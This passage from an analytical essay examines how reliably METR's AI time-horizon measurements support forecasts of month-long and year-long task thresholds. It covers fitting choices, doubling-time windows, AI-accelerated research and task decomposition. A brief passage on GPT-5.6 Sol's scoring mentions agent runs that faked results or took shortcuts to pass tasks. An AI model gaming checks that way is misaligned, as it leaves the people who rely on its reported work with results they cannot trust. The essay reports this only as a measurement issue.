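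These three models are no longer the strongest. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that both models top the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Kinniment and colleagues write in the full title of METR's November post that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### How much the analysis matters

Because the best models fail so few tasks, METR's results for them also depend on how it fits the curve. Alexander Barry examined this in a March 2026 note for METR, after METR found a mistake in its analysis.

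The mistake was a penalty on steep slopes. The fit was supposed to find the horizon $h$ and slope $\beta$ that best explained a model's results, but METR's software also subtracted a term proportional to $\beta^2$, which made every fitted curve a little too flat. A strong model passes most tasks in the suite, so most of its data are at lengths where its success rate is above 50%. A flatter curve through the same data falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon was too long. Weak models' horizons came out too short. METR fixed the mistake on 3 March, which cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or 0.3 doublings.

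Even without the penalty, failures on very easy tasks can make the curve too flat. METR's standard curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. One failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% adds as much to the fitting loss as ten failures on tasks with a predicted rate of 50%. A flatter curve avoids this large loss by predicting a lower success rate on the easy tasks.

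Barry demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, yet its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The 12-hour figure is therefore partly a product of the formula, because it depends on how the model performs on 10-minute tasks.

He then tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the data. Some curves allowed for occasional failures on easy tasks, and one gave every model the same slope. Others assumed no formula and followed the average success rate as tasks got longer. For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differed by a factor of about 2. The estimates for most other models varied less.

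Barry lists results for four of the curves after an adjustment for errors in human times, along with the size of the adjustment. Undoing the adjustment gives the original values for Opus 4.6:

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon, adjusted for errors in human times |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's standard logistic | 12.0 hours | 1 h 10 min | 7.6 hours |
| Logistic with success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 1 h 17 min | 7.1 hours |
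| Weibull, a curve from survival analysis | 11.2 hours | 1 h 8 min | 6.8 hours |
| Logistic with one slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 1 h 36 min | 7.9 hours |

The curve with one slope for all models deserves more weight than the others. Barry tested each method by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the model's results on it. The shared slope gave the best predictions on both of his error measures, and it puts Opus 4.6's horizon half a doubling below METR's published value. The test can't show which curve is right beyond 30 hours, though, because there are no tasks of that length to leave out.

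Barry gets the adjusted values in the last column by adding artificial errors to the human times, seeing how far the horizon moves, and extrapolating backwards to zero error. He warns against relying on the exact figures, but he expects errors in human times to make the best models' horizons too long.

In another check, he capped every task's human time at eight hours. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by only 10 to 15%, and some remained above eight hours. He takes this as reassurance that the long horizons don't come from a few tasks whose human times were badly overestimated. The check also shows how readily the formula extrapolates, since horizons above eight hours are longer than any task in the fit.

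Removing a handful of tasks changed Opus 4.6's estimated horizon more than most changes of curve did. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench tasks, so Barry repeated the analysis with only the private tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop came from removing the RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.6 had done far better than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 had never completed.

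Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on the public tasks, though that would be an obvious explanation for the gain. METR's simple checks also found no sign that the model had memorised them. RE-Bench tasks involve making code faster or improving a result, which Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at. Barry suspects that its gain on them just shows how much a few tasks can matter. Five tasks out of 228 changed the leading model's horizon by 0.7 doublings, more than twice the effect of the mistake METR had to correct.

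Barry concludes that the choice of tasks is the largest source of uncertainty and that reasonable changes to the analysis mostly stay within METR's intervals. This is true, but only because the intervals are so wide. Since most of the changes lower the 50% horizons of recent models, the errors are unlikely to cancel out, and the true 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 is more likely to be below 12 hours than above.

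### Measuring at 80% instead

Some of these problems are specific to the 50% horizon. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI progress, responds to a forecaster's worry that Mythos Preview had "broken" METR's chart. He argues that the model has exhausted the tasks only at the 50% level, and that the suite still has plenty of room for measuring horizons at 80% or 95% success.

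Opus 4.6's 80% time horizon is between one and two hours. METR has many tasks of that length, and most of their times come from timing people on them. A forecaster whose threshold uses an 80% success rate can therefore start from a value well inside the measured range.

The 80% horizon is further from the threshold, however, and its value depends on the slope of the fitted curve. On METR's standard curve, Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, compared with a sixth to a quarter for the models in the 2025 paper. If all models share one slope, it is about a fifth. The standard curve gives a lower ratio because it is flatter, partly as a result of those failures on easy tasks.

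An 80% horizon can also be defined in more than one way. METR defines it as the task length at which the average success rate across tasks is 80%. Jonas Moss, whose analysis Zhao cites, instead looks at a typical task and allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. The choice of definition changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. A few very hard tasks lower the average without affecting the typical task, so the right definition depends on whether a forecaster cares about the whole mix of work or a typical task.

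### The curve beyond the longest task

Once a model's 50% horizon is above the range of the tasks, its value depends on the shape of the success curve where there are no data. One simple idea is that a model has the same chance of failing in each hour of a task, where hours are still human time. A model with a 50% horizon of $h$ then completes a task of length $t$ with probability

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

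The horizon works like a half-life because each additional $h$ hours of task length halves the model's chance of success. On a task ten times as long as the horizon, that chance is $2^{-10}$, or about 0.1%.

METR's standard curve falls much more slowly. Written without logarithms, it is

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

which statisticians call a log-logistic curve. With an exponent $\beta$ of 0.8, the chance of success at ten times the horizon is about 14%. The two curves are easy to confuse near the horizon but not far from it:

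| Task length | Constant failure rate | Log-logistic, exponent 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the horizon | 93% | 86% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 36% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 25% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 14% |

In the running example, a work-month is a little over ten times the 16-hour horizon. The log-logistic curve predicts that the model would complete about one work-month task in eight, while a constant failure rate predicts about one in 1,400.

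The shape of the success curve matters just as much when a horizon is inferred from shorter tasks. Suppose a model completes 80% of tasks that take people 20 hours, and METR has no tasks longer than that. If the failure rate is constant, the model's 50% horizon is 62 hours. Under a log-logistic curve with an exponent of 0.8, it is 113 hours. With an exponent of 0.6, which is about what METR's standard curve implies for Opus 4.6, it is around 200 hours, already more than a work-month.

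The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the constant failure rate in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) and found that it explained the data of Kwa and colleagues well. In January 2026 Fergus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves, which allow the failure rate to change as tasks get longer, and found that the rate declined. Hamilton's values for the best models imply a success rate of 0.4% to 6% at ten times the horizon. Ord changed his mind in February, in *Hazard rates for AI agents decline as a task goes on*, where the hazard rate is the chance that a system that hasn't failed yet will fail in the next moment.

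If Ord's new view is right, a model that has got through the first 20 hours of a task is less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first. That would be good reason to expect decent success rates on very long tasks. But Zhao argues that METR's curves can't show that the risk of failure falls during a task, because differences between tasks produce the same pattern.

To see why, suppose a model's failure rate is constant within each task, with a half-life of 4 hours on the half of tasks that are hard for it and 64 hours on the easy half. Its 50% horizon across all tasks is about 12 hours. By 40 hours it fails nearly all the hard tasks, so the remaining successes are on easy ones and the average failure rate has dropped. At ten times the horizon, the model still succeeds 13% of the time, almost exactly as the log-logistic curve predicts, even though its failure rate never declines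 within any task.

Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao proves more generally that any log-logistic curve with an exponent of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate. Such a curve could also come from tasks whose failure rate rises as the work goes on, as it would if early mistakes caused later ones.

Repeated runs provide some of the missing information, because how often two runs on the same task have the same result shows how much tasks differ. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks. If it always solves the same half of the tasks, two runs on the same task will both succeed 50% of the time. If it has a 50% chance on every task, they will both succeed only 25% of the time. Zhao uses how often results match to work out what happens within a task.

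None of the intervals in Zhao's main analyses clearly indicates a failure rate that falls over the course of a task. In METR's original data, comparing runs from different batches suggests a rising rate for each of the five strongest models. In TH1.1, the same comparison suggests a rising rate for only three of the five models with enough data, and no model shows a clear rise when Zhao uses only tasks with measured human times. These results depend on assumptions that METR's data can't verify, for example that a long task is like a short one continued for longer. Zhao says that settling the question would take experiments on the same task at several lengths.

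Curves can agree across the measured range and then separate beyond it, which matters more to a forecaster. The mixture of easy and hard tasks stays within five percentage points of the log-logistic curve up to ten times the horizon, and data as scattered as METR's couldn't distinguish the two. At a hundred times the horizon, or about 1,200 hours, the log-logistic curve still gives a 2.5% chance of success, while the mixture gives one in a million. Choosing between them requires testing longer tasks, because no theory of how AI agents fail is good enough yet.

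### Choosing a starting value

A forecaster still has to start somewhere. The readings for these three models put the thresholds at very different distances:

| Reading | Time horizon | Doublings to a work-month | Doublings to a work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, lower end | 5 hours | 5.1 | 8.6 |
| Opus 4.6, estimate | 12 hours | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| Opus 4.6, upper end | 66 hours | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| Mythos Preview, lower end | 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 7.9 |
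| Mythos Preview, "at least" | 16 hours | 3.4 | 7.0 |
| Mythos Preview, upper end | 55 hours | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, lowest | 11.3 hours | 3.9 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, middle | 71 hours | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, highest | Over 270 hours | Already passed | Under 2.9 |

The simplest option is to use a lower bound. A forecaster who only wants to know the greatest remaining distance to the work-month could start Mythos Preview at 8.5 hours and say that the milestone is probably no more than 4.3 doublings away. Starting at 16 hours is less cautious than "at least" suggests, because METR's own interval extends well below it. Neither number is a best guess, and treating either as one will make the forecast too late if the model's true horizon is much longer.

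Another option is to leave out every value above 16 hours and extrapolate from the last model below that limit. This avoids the least reliable readings but introduces a bias. Among models with true horizons near 16 hours, some will measure above the limit and others below it by chance. If the high readings are dropped, the remaining models will, as a group, look weaker than they are. It is better to keep a model that measures above the limit in the data as "more than 16 hours", just as survival analysis records a person who gave up on a task after 40 hours as needing "more than 40 hours".

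It is usually best to start the forecast from the whole interval, even though this makes the forecast look vague. For Mythos Preview, the starting point is then between 1.6 and 4.3 doublings below the work-month. Even that range is too narrow, because METR's bootstrap assumes that the human times are exact and the standard curve is correct. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for errors in the human times widens the intervals only slightly, but using a different curve can lower a recent model's horizon by up to 35%, which adds another 0.6 doublings to the gap.

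Averaging the three readings for GPT-5.6 Sol would make no sense, because they measure different things. The strictest scoring, which gives 11.3 hours, best suits a manager who wants finished software, because she has no use for a run that faked its result. But strict scoring may understate what the model can do, since a model that takes a shortcut might have managed the task without it. To find out, METR would have to block the shortcuts and run those tasks again.

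## Extending the trend to the threshold

Once a forecaster has a starting horizon and a threshold, the waiting time $W$ takes one multiplication:

$$W = nD$$

Here $n$ is the number of doublings between the two and $D$ is the doubling time. In the running example, the work-month is 3.4 doublings above 16 hours and the work-year is 7.0. If horizons double every six months, AI systems will reach the work-month in about 20 months and the work-year in about 42.

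An error in the starting horizon changes the number of doublings needed by the same amount whether the threshold is a work-month or a work-year, but the effect of an error in the doubling time $D$ grows with the number of doublings needed. If $D$ is 50% too long, the forecast is late by 1.7 true doubling times at the work-month and 3.5 at the work-year.

### Where the fit begins

METR gets the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the best models' horizons against their release dates. The result depends heavily on which models go into the fit. In its January 2026 update, METR reported three windows, which give very different waits in the running example:

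| Models released since | Doubling time | METR's interval | Wait for a work-month | Wait for a work-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | None given for TH1.1 | 22 months | 45 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | 15 months | 30 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | None given | 10 months | 20 months |

The interval in the middle row implies a wait of 12 to 18 months until the time horizon reaches one work-month. The other two windows give waits outside that range. So the forecaster's choice of starting year affects the forecast more than the statistical uncertainty that METR reports.

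The 89-day figure is so low partly because it starts in 2024 and so leaves out a slow period. On the new tasks, GPT-4 (March 2023) has a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-4o, released 14 months later, has a horizon of 5 or 6 minutes, which is less than one doubling. From GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, horizons grew from 6 minutes to 320, or 5.7 doublings in 18 months, at about 98 days each. Starting from GPT-4 instead gives an average of about 150 days. Leaving out the slow period is right if something about AI development changed permanently in 2024, but if progress alternates between fast and slow periods, the forecast should account for future slow periods too.

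Shorter windows also contain fewer models. TH1.1 has only 11 models that were the best at their release, and the 2024 window excludes the 2023 versions of GPT-4. The LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that METR's data show a trend over several years but are too noisy to show one over shorter periods. Its example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, which was obviously more capable than GPT-4 even though METR's intervals for the two models overlap substantially.

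In the extreme case, a forecaster could fit the trend to just Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months apart. Their estimated horizons of about 5 and 12 hours imply a doubling time of two months. But Opus 4.6's interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the pair is compatible with anything from almost no growth to a doubling every 20 days. This range somewhat overstates the uncertainty, because the two estimates share some of their error.

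The choice of tasks also affects the slope. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and is 131 days on TH1.1. METR attributes the change to lower horizons for older models and higher horizons for newer ones. In the 32 months between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the old suite and 6.5 times on TH1.1. METR points out that 131 days is within the old suite's interval (129 to 211 days), but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval describes what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks in TH1.1 were already in the old suite.

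All three figures predate the March correction described in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The correction changes the slope only slightly. Cutting the newest model's horizon by 20% removes 0.3 of the 5.7 doublings since GPT-4o, which would lengthen the doubling time from 89 days to about 94.

### When the doublings change length

So far every doubling has taken the same time, which is what steady exponential growth means. The doublings could also get shorter, or longer. Suppose the first takes $D$ and each one after it is shorter than the last by a fraction $s$. The second then takes $D(1-s)$, the third $D(1-s)^2$, and so on, and the sum of the first $n$ is

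$$W = D\,\frac{1-(1-s)^n}{s}$$

With $s = 0.1$ and $n = 7$, the wait is $5.2D$ instead of $7D$. A negative $s$ describes growth that slows, so the same formula covers both cases:

| Each doubling, compared with the last | Wait for a work-month | Wait for a work-year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% shorter | 2.7 D | 3.9 D |
| 10% shorter | 3.0 D | 5.2 D |
| The same | 3.4 D | 7.0 D |
| 10% longer | 3.8 D | 9.4 D |
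| 20% longer | 4.3 D | 12.8 D |

For the work-month, the longest wait in the table is only 1.6 times the shortest, less than the factor of 2.2 between METR's longest and shortest doubling times. For the work-year, it is more than three times the shortest. Forecasts for month-long tasks therefore depend mainly on the fitting window, while forecasts for year-long tasks also depend on the shape of the trend.

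Forecasts are even more uncertain for thresholds beyond a work-year. Thomas Kwa wrote in his note for METR that one parameter of the AI Futures Project's model, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", can move the arrival of the first Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. The parameter sets how quickly the doublings shorten, and Kwa says there is little data on it. In the running example, three work-years at 80% success is nearly 11 doublings away, and the formula would give times from $4.6D$ to $31D$ across the rows of the table.

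The data so far are a poor guide to $s$. The 6.5 doublings from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 could have taken 152 days each, or the first could have taken 199 days and each later one 10% less than the one before, so that horizons were doubling every 100 days or so by the end. Both paths begin and end at the same horizons. Halfway through, in July 2024, their horizons are 33 and 23 minutes, which differ by a factor of about 1.5. Kwa puts the usual error on a single model's horizon at about a factor of two in each direction, so measuring any one model from that summer could not show which path was right.

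After November 2025 the two paths separate quickly. The next seven doublings take 35 months on the steady path and 17 on the other.

GPT-4o's time horizon of 5 or 6 minutes is well below both paths, which fits a lull followed by a burst better than any smooth curve. If the burst continues at a constant 98 days per doubling, seven more doublings will take 23 months. But GPT-4o is a single model, and its time horizon is one of the noisy measurements that make the curves hard to tell apart, so it is weak evidence for a bend in the trend.

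### Room for more reinforcement learning

The burst plausibly came from AI companies scaling up reinforcement learning, and that cause is also a reason to expect the burst to end. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Scaling this up produced the reasoning models that began with OpenAI's o1 in late 2024.

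Spending on a new kind of training can grow fast while it is small. A company that devotes 1% of its training compute to reinforcement learning can multiply that amount by ten and increase its total by only 9%. If the share is already half, multiplying it by ten makes the total 5.5 times as large. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of the budget, it can't grow much faster than the total budget, and time horizons might go back to growing at their earlier pace.

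Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up on three measures, mostly covering programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check the answers. Progress didn't accelerate in the same way on WeirdML V2, a set of machine learning problems that models attempt without external tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because companies haven't focused their reinforcement learning on that setup. But it has only about a year of WeirdML data from before the reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real change.

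A slowdown delays a threshold only if it starts before AI systems reach that threshold. Suppose horizons double every 89 days for one more year and every 196 days after that. The first year covers 4.1 doublings, so AI systems still reach the work-month in 10 months, before growth slows. They reach the work-year in 30 months instead of 20. If growth slows immediately, they reach the work-month in 22 months.

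### AI that speeds up AI research

Growth could also get faster, because AI companies increasingly use AI to build the next models. METR tried to measure how much this was happening at Anthropic. It worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its report on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain. In a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, METR says it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

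The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

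A faster-rising index doesn't show that AI is the cause. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, and it attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. Luisa Rodriguez, who covered the report for the 80,000 Hours podcast, notes that the acceleration began in October 2025, around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Researchers also told METR that AI had sped up their work a great deal. Some estimates in informal Slack polls went as high as 12 times, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered with little thought, and a researcher who works faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

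The biggest problem is that outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should.

The philosopher Toby Ord has challenged the public part of METR's evidence. He argues that Mythos came out of a much larger training run, that such runs usually bring a one-off jump, and that after allowing for this jump, the index has risen only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR relied mainly on other evidence, all of which Anthropic redacted. That is a fair defence of METR, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to prefer the 1.9 figure to 1.4.

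Anthropic may also have been catching up with other companies. Its speed-up looks smaller when measured against their models instead of its own past, and METR accepts catching up as a possible explanation. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to weaken it, but was convinced. Naam reports that two other economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis doesn't settle how much AI contributed. METR adds that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison.

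For a forecast of time horizons, the cause matters less than whether the speed-up carries over and lasts. Naam gives a rule of thumb for converting one measure into the other, in which five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If that rule holds for AECI too, and for 50% horizons, an index that rises twice as fast means a doubling time half as long. METR's comparison period of March 2024 to October 2025 is close to the window behind the 89-day figure, so that is the doubling time to divide:

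| Speed-up | Doubling time | Wait for a work-month | Wait for a work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 days | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1.3 (METR's low figure) | 68 days | 8 months | 16 months |
| 1.4 (Ord) | 64 days | 7 months | 15 months |
| 1.9 (AECI) | 47 days | 5 months | 11 months |
| 3 (METR's high figure) | 30 days | 3 months | 7 months |

These waits are based on the assumption that the best model from any company improves as fast as Anthropic's models do. If part of Anthropic's progress was catching up, the waits in the lower rows are too short for the frontier. Dividing a doubling time fitted to models from 2026 would count some of the speed-up twice, because those models' horizons already reflect part of it.

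The table also treats the speed-up as a single step, after which each doubling takes the same time again. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though its view changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident. It also can't rule out that the speed-up will keep growing. In that case, each doubling would be shorter than the last, and $s$ would be above zero.

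### Growth on real research tasks

AECI, like METR's task suite, consists of tasks that are easy to grade. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports data on its researchers' actual work, which is messier. It estimates that the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

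Naam argues from OpenAI's data that this apparently rapid progress is actually slow. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents can handle with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

The 50% horizon can grow quickly while the 80% horizon grows slowly. The success curve from the first section, drawn through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 133 minutes in October, or one doubling every five months. The 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, or one doubling every year and a half. The agents got much better at long tasks they used to fail, but the curve became flatter, so the length of task they can complete reliably hardly changed.

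The exact numbers are not very reliable, because each curve has only two points and the 80% values lie far below the two hours where these data begin. But they do show how a forecaster could go wrong by assuming that the two horizons grow at similar rates, as they did in the 2025 paper. A forecast for a threshold set at 80% success has to use the doubling time of 80% horizons.

### How earlier extrapolations did

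About nine months after METR published the paper with its original trend, Kwa noted that horizons had grown roughly sixfold. The paper's headline doubling time of seven months predicts growth by a factor of 2.4 over that period, so a forecast based on it would have been 1.3 doublings too low. Kwa nonetheless thinks the paper did well on what mattered most, the slope of the long-run trend.

The miss barely changed the long-run slope. When METR refitted the whole series in January 2026, with Opus 4.5 included, the doubling time was still 196 days, though the line fitted the points slightly less well. Because the fit covers six years of data, the newest models can diverge from it for a long time before it changes much, so refitting is a slow way to detect a change in the trend.

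Cotra's January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour time horizon at the end of the year had the same problem. At the long-run pace of a little under two doublings a year, the time horizon would have grown from Opus 4.5's five hours to somewhat below 20. She went a little higher because she suspected recent growth was faster, and put her 20th percentile at 15 hours and her 80th at 40.

Cotra's whole forecast range depends on the period used to fit the trend. Opus 4.5 came out about 400 days before the end of 2026. Over that time, a five-hour time horizon would grow to about 21 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, about 42 hours with 131 days, and about 113 hours with 89 days. Cotra's median was close to 21 hours, and her 80th percentile was close to 42. The 113-hour figure is nearly three times her 80th percentile. METR published its new doubling times two weeks after she made the forecast.

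By early March, Opus 4.6's results had changed Cotra's mind. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and ten months of the year remained. She no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess for the year-end time horizon was over 100 hours, about where the 89-day trend leads.

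So the trend fitted to the long window was too slow twice in a row, and the one fitted to the most recent window would have done better both times. That favours the shorter doubling times for a threshold as close as the work-month. The evidence is weaker than two successes would normally provide, because both tests fall within the same burst of growth, and a fit to recent models will look good until the burst ends. Cotra's revised guess, which she qualified with "if we could measure this", can't provide a third test yet because it is several times longer than anything TH1.1 can measure.

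## Whether task length keeps its meaning at weeks and months

METR's success curve treats every doubling of task length as the same increase in difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from one month to two. METR can check this only up to about 30 hours, where its tasks end. Forecasts of a one-month or one-year horizon assume that the pattern also holds for much longer tasks.

The date when AI systems reach a given time horizon depends on how fast they improve and on how much harder long tasks are than short ones. Even if companies keep improving their models at today's pace, horizons will grow faster if month-long tasks are only slightly harder than week-long ones, and slower if they are much harder.

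### Converting human time to difficulty

In October 2026 Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption on METR's public results for 26 AI systems and the 228 tasks of TH1.1. They replaced the logarithm of human time in METR's formula with a flexible curve $f$:

$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta\, f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a system's ability, and $f(\log_2 t)$ is the difficulty of a task with human time $t$. The function $f$ is a spline, a smooth curve built from joined pieces, and its only constraint is that difficulty never falls as tasks get longer. If each doubling of human time added the same amount of difficulty, $f$ would be a straight line.

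All 26 systems share the same $f$. METR earlier tried fitting a separate spline to each system, but this didn't improve its predictions. With one shared curve, every system's results help estimate how hard tasks of a given length are.

The curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI system, a typical 30-minute task in METR's suite is barely harder than a typical 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

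Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a more elaborate version, in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty and repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. To compare the methods, they split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. Both versions predicted better than a straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from older systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems the fitted curves nearly coincide, so the paper gives little reason to change a current starting value.

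They take METR's human times as given, so errors in those times could explain part of the flat stretch.

Their most useful result for forecasters is that each system's ability $\alpha$, plotted on a suitable scale, almost exactly matched METR's published horizons, and more closely than the horizons from their own curve did. METR fits a straight line through a model's results at all lengths, so its estimates reflect performance on the whole suite, and the flat stretch has little effect on them. The steady trend on METR's chart is therefore better evidence of steady growth in ability than of steady growth in hours. To convert future ability into hours, a forecaster needs to know $f$ at lengths for which METR has no tasks.

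### If the curve bends beyond a day

Nguyen and Fithian warn that there is no reason in advance to expect the roughly straight relationship to hold for longer tasks. Beyond a day, the curve could be unusually flat or steep, and a method that assumes a straight line wouldn't reveal the bend.

In the running example, suppose ability keeps growing at its current pace and the curve stays straight up to 30 hours. The first 0.9 doublings then take the usual time. The rest of the wait depends on how much difficulty each further doubling of human time adds:

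| Difficulty added by each doubling beyond 30 hours | Wait for a work-month, in current doubling times | Wait for a work-year, in current doubling times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Half as much as now | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| The same as now | 3.4 | 7.0 |
| Twice as much as now | 5.9 | 13.0 |

The top row is extreme, but METR's suite contains a flat stretch that covers 3.9 doublings. Another stretch of the same width starting at 30 hours would end at 450 hours. AI systems' time horizons would then pass one work-month almost as soon as they reached 30 hours, and would reach one work-year after 3.1 current doubling times instead of 7.0.

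If the curve is shallow, a system that had just reached a one-month horizon would be only slightly better, at every task length, than one with a 30-hour horizon. If the curve is steep, the one-month horizon would come later but represent a much larger improvement.

### What a month of work contains

There are good reasons to suspect a steep curve for real work. Suppose a company asks an engineer to replace its billing system in a month. She has to get the sales and finance teams to agree on what an invoice should show. In the second week, sales signs a customer who pays in a way nobody planned for. Only one colleague knows why forty old customers don't pay a certain fee. She won't find out whether the system works until the first real invoices go out, and if it charges customers twice, the company has to refund them and may lose some.

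METR's tasks contain very little of this. Witkin quotes METR's own account of how they differ from real work: a program scores every task, no task involves other agents, and few tasks limit resources or punish mistakes. Lee points out that in real workplaces, goals can change during a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether it went well. Newsroom America reports that METR has begun to test judgement, and that AI systems designed evaluations for its staff, who found none of them useful.

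Short jobs in a company have some of the same complications, but they are much easier to remove. The engineer can hand over a one-hour bug with a paragraph of explanation. She could hand over the billing system that way only after writing down every exemption and settling every disagreement, which is a large part of the month's work. A self-contained one-month task therefore probably leaves out more of what makes the real job hard than a self-contained one-hour task does.

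However, the engineer also spends part of the month sitting in meetings, reading old documents, and recalling where she left off before the weekend. An AI system can read the documents much faster, and it has fewer people to consult if it also does the work of several of her colleagues. These hours lengthen the task for a person but add little difficulty for an AI system, so they would flatten the curve. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

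It is unclear how much help an AI system with a very long horizon would be allowed. In his note for METR, Thomas Kwa writes that a three-year horizon could mean the AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole project alone. He says there is no right answer, because METR's suite has no tasks that involve repeated exchanges with a person.

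The two readings can imply very different horizons. If weekly feedback turned the project into a series of separate 40-hour tasks, a system would need a horizon only 1.3 doublings above 16 hours to have a 50% chance of completing each one. For three work-years without help, it would need a horizon 8.5 doublings above 16 hours. The first number is too optimistic, because a week's work in the second year depends on decisions from the first. But a forecaster who doesn't say how much feedback the AI gets could mean anything between the two.

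### Breaking a project into shorter pieces

The usual reply is that nobody does a month-long task in one piece. People divide it into jobs of a few hours or days, and an AI system could do the same. On this view, a system that can do each job can do the whole project, so a one-month horizon requires no ability beyond what today's tasks already measure.

This is right for some projects. If a company wants 40 reports translated, a bad translation of one doesn't damage the others, and someone can redo it. But the parts of the billing system depend on each other. Suppose the engineer divides the work into ten pieces of about two days each and starts with the format for customer records. Her format passes all its tests. In the eighth piece, when she moves the old invoices across, she discovers that some customers have two contracts and the format has room for only one. She now has to change the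 first piece and probably much of the six built on it.

For a project like this to have an even chance of success, with no one correcting mistakes, each of the ten pieces must succeed 93% of the time. If she uses forty pieces of about four hours, each is easier but must succeed 98.3% of the time. METR can't measure a horizon as long as the whole project, and dividing the project up doesn't solve the problem, because METR can't measure success rates that high either. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, more than TH1.1 has in total.

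Checking the pieces helps a great deal. Suppose an AI system gets each of the ten pieces right 80% of the time, a checker looks at every piece, and the system tries again whenever the checker finds a mistake:

| Share of bad pieces the checker catches | Chance that all ten pieces are right |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Half | 31% |
| 90% | 78% |

These figures assume that each new attempt has the same 80% chance of success, which is generous, because a model that fails a task often fails it again. They also assume that a mistake is visible as soon as the piece is finished, but the customer records looked fine for seven pieces. Decomposition works well when feedback is early and accurate, and long projects often lack such feedback.

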